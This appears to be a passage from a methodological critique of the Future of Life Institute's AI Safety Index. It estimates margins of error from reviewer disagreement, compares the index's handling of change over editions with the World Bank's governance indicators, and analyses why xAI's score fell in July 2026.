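| Neighbours | Gap | Survives at a third of a grade | Survives at a whole grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | Yes | Yes, barely |
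| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | Yes | No |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | Yes, barely | No |

The lower level of disagreement is probably too optimistic for some grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) gives domain scores to two decimals. Meta and Z.ai each scored 0.33 for Existential Safety. There is no grade between an F (0) and a D− (0.7), so some reviewers must have given these companies an F and others a higher grade. An average of 0.33 requires a standard deviation of at least about 0.35. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.00, so every reviewer in that domain gave them an F.

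The margins would also be wider with fewer reviewers. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and in December the institute required only three grades for a domain score. With three reviewers per domain, the thresholds would rise to 0.18 at the lower level of disagreement and 0.55 at the higher, and only the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would exceed 0.55.

A halo effect would widen the margins of error further. If each reviewer's error about a developer were the same in all six domains, averaging the domains would not reduce it, and the thresholds would be 0.29 and 0.88. At 0.88, no gap between developers with adjacent ranks would be significant. Google DeepMind would still be significantly ahead of Z.ai, by 1.13. With seven reviewers, the division between the top three and the bottom five therefore holds under every assumption here, though Meta's exact place between the two groups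 is less certain.

These margins measure only disagreement between reviewers. A mistake in the evidence they all read would not widen the margins, however much it distorted the scores.

The institute could replace these guesses with real margins, because it has the individual grades. It could publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain without naming anyone. If a domain has only three reviewers, a reader could perhaps guess some of the grades, so for domains that small the institute could publish a single standard deviation, averaged over all the developers.

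Letter grades can exaggerate small changes too. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July, which the institute's table shows as a drop from C+ to C, with a downward arrow. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11, almost four times as much, but its grade stayed at D−. The December edition confirms that the institute also rounds domain scores down. Google DeepMind scored 2.68 in Risk Assessment and received a C+, although a B− starts at 2.7. The July edition left out the exact domain scores, so readers can no longer tell how close a company came to the next grade.

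### How the World Bank repaired its comparisons over time

The old WGI model fixed the world average at zero and recalculated every year how each source used its scale. Suppose a source's average score for all countries rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and one standard deviation of governance corresponds to 0.25 on its scale. The old model would then match 0.55, instead of 0.50, to the world average of zero. A country that the source scored 0.60 in both years would still fall from (0.60 − 0.50)/0.25 = 0.4 to (0.60 − 0.55)/0.25 = 0.2.

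The revised model uses the same set of values for each source every year. It keeps this source's reference point at 0.50, so the country stays at 0.4. If the other sources show the same improvement, the world average rises by 0.2. The 0–100 scale makes the change easier to read because the imaginary worst and best countries stay in the same place every year.

This repair works only if the sources' standards stay constant. If experts became more lenient everywhere, the old model would cancel out the change, whereas the new one would show it as better government. Neither model can distinguish more lenient ratings from a real improvement.

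The old restriction may have done little harm, since Kaufmann and Kraay found only negligible changes in the world average. Jiang and colleagues use the revised model and find a significant rise in Regulatory Quality since 1996 and in Government Effectiveness until about 2016. They find no clear trend in Rule of Law or Control of Corruption.

The intervals around these world averages need some caution because they don't cover changes that affect all economies, such as a source scoring more generously or a new source being added. To calculate them, the World Bank removes a random tenth of economies, averages the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times, so the intervals show only how much the average depends on which economies it includes.

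The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies against absolute standards, so a company's grade does not depend on how other companies perform. But grades can still shift between editions if the people applying the standards change or judge differently. The fix for relative scoring in the Worldwide Governance Indicators has a similar weakness.

### What else changes between editions

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) covers seven developers, so readers can follow most of them through three editions.

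| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Anthropic's score has hardly moved, but DeepSeek's rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55 within a year. In December the institute credited DeepSeek for its work on technical standards and because its employees spoke more openly about severe risks. But the company's safety practices are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much, particularly as it had no published safety framework in December or in July 2026.

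The institute also changed how it measured them. In December 2025 it introduced the summaries of Chinese regulation, and the two Chinese developers it had graded before, Z.ai and DeepSeek, rose sharply. In the same edition it replaced two one-off tests of robustness with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. In July 2026 it added two more indicators, both in Current Harms, and extended its notes on regulation to American state laws.

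The panel also changed more than the institute's description suggests. It gained Robert Trager but lost two of its eight December reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley.

Developers also release new models between editions, so even an unchanged benchmark tests a different product. The index should record that change, but a new indicator or reviewer can move a score even when nothing at the company has changed.

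Adding a developer matters less. Mistral entered in last place, so it could not lower any other developer's rank, although its weak record might have made the others look better to reviewers who were supposed to ignore such comparisons.

### xAI's fall from fourth to seventh

The institute lists "xAI deteriorates" among its key findings, and Axios reported that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. These ranks are a poor guide to how the scores changed. In December, only 0.19 separated the developers in fourth to eighth place, so xAI's fourth place meant little. Meta would have taken fourth place in July even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the developers just above it in December had all fallen below 1.10.

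xAI's score gives better evidence. It fell by 0.52, more than disagreement between reviewers would easily explain. With eight reviewers in December and seven in July, the smallest significant change would be 0.12 if they differed by a third of a grade, and 0.35 if they differed by a whole grade. DeepSeek's fall was slightly larger but cost it only one place, and the institute did not list it as a key finding.

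Four things that could explain xAI's fall happened at about the same time. Reports emerged that people had used its model Grok to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale and fake nude images of people, including minors. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the institute's survey. The institute added its indicators on incidents and military use, and the panel changed. The domain scores help to separate these explanations. The July letter grades give only a range for each domain, so the table gives a range for each domain's contribution to the overall fall.

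| Domain | xAI's score, Dec. 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Contribution to the fall of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.18 | D− | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Current Harms | 0.57 | F | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 | D | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Existential Safety | 0.40 | F | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.20 | F | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | D | 0.15 to 0.20 |

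The two new indicators cannot explain most of xAI's fall, because both are in the Current Harms domain. xAI had already failed that domain in December, partly because of a very poor benchmark result. Even if every reviewer gave xAI an F in it in July, the domain would account for less than a fifth of the total fall.

The same limit applies to the reports about Grok, except where they also affected grades in other domains, for example through the indicator on reporting serious incidents. This is a weakness in the scale, because a developer's score in a domain can barely fall once it is near zero, however serious the new harm.

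xAI's missing survey answers are a more promising explanation. Its grades fell most in Information Sharing and probably in Governance and Accountability, the domains where survey answers matter most. In December, xAI used the survey to describe who oversees whistleblowing, how it keeps investigations independent and how it protects staff who report concerns. Meta didn't answer the survey in December but did in July, and its grades rose in both domains, which also fits this explanation.

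But developers whose participation did not change also did worse in these domains:

| Developer | Answered in December | Answered in July | Change in Governance & Accountability | Change in Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | No | −0.50 to −1.20 | −0.90 to −1.20 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | −0.38 to −1.08 | −0.62 to −0.92 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | −0.44 to −1.14 | −0.74 to −1.04 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | −0.34 to −0.64 | −0.24 to −0.54 |
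| Meta | No | Yes | +0.02 to +0.42 | +0.45 to +0.85 |

The overall scores of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell by 0.30 on average, more than half of xAI's fall, and whatever lowered them may also have lowered xAI's. The comparison is imperfect, because these three companies work under Chinese regulation and their conduct may also have changed. Still, it is unsafe to attribute all of xAI's fall to xAI itself.

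A change in the panel could have affected all four companies. The panel probably did not become stricter overall, because the top three developers' scores barely moved. But reviewers who were less forgiving of missing evidence would mainly lower the grades of developers that disclose little. Suppose the two reviewers who left had graded these companies one full grade higher than their colleagues did, and the new member agreed with the rest. If everyone graded every domain, the companies' scores would fall by 2/8, or 0.25, without any change in their behaviour. That is close to the average fall of the three Chinese developers. The confidential grades would show whether anything like this happened.

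The institute could check this without collecting new evidence by comparing each domain's December and July averages using only the reviewers who graded that domain both times. If xAI's score still fell by about 0.5, the change of panel would not be the reason. A reviewer's standards can also change over time, so the institute could ask the current panel to regrade a few of the December evidence sheets and compare the new grades with the original ones.

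New indicators need a separate check. The institute cannot easily recalculate old editions the way the World Bank did for the WGI, but it could ask reviewers to grade a domain with and without any indicator new that year. It could then measure changes between editions using the old set of indicators and base the new ranking on the full set.
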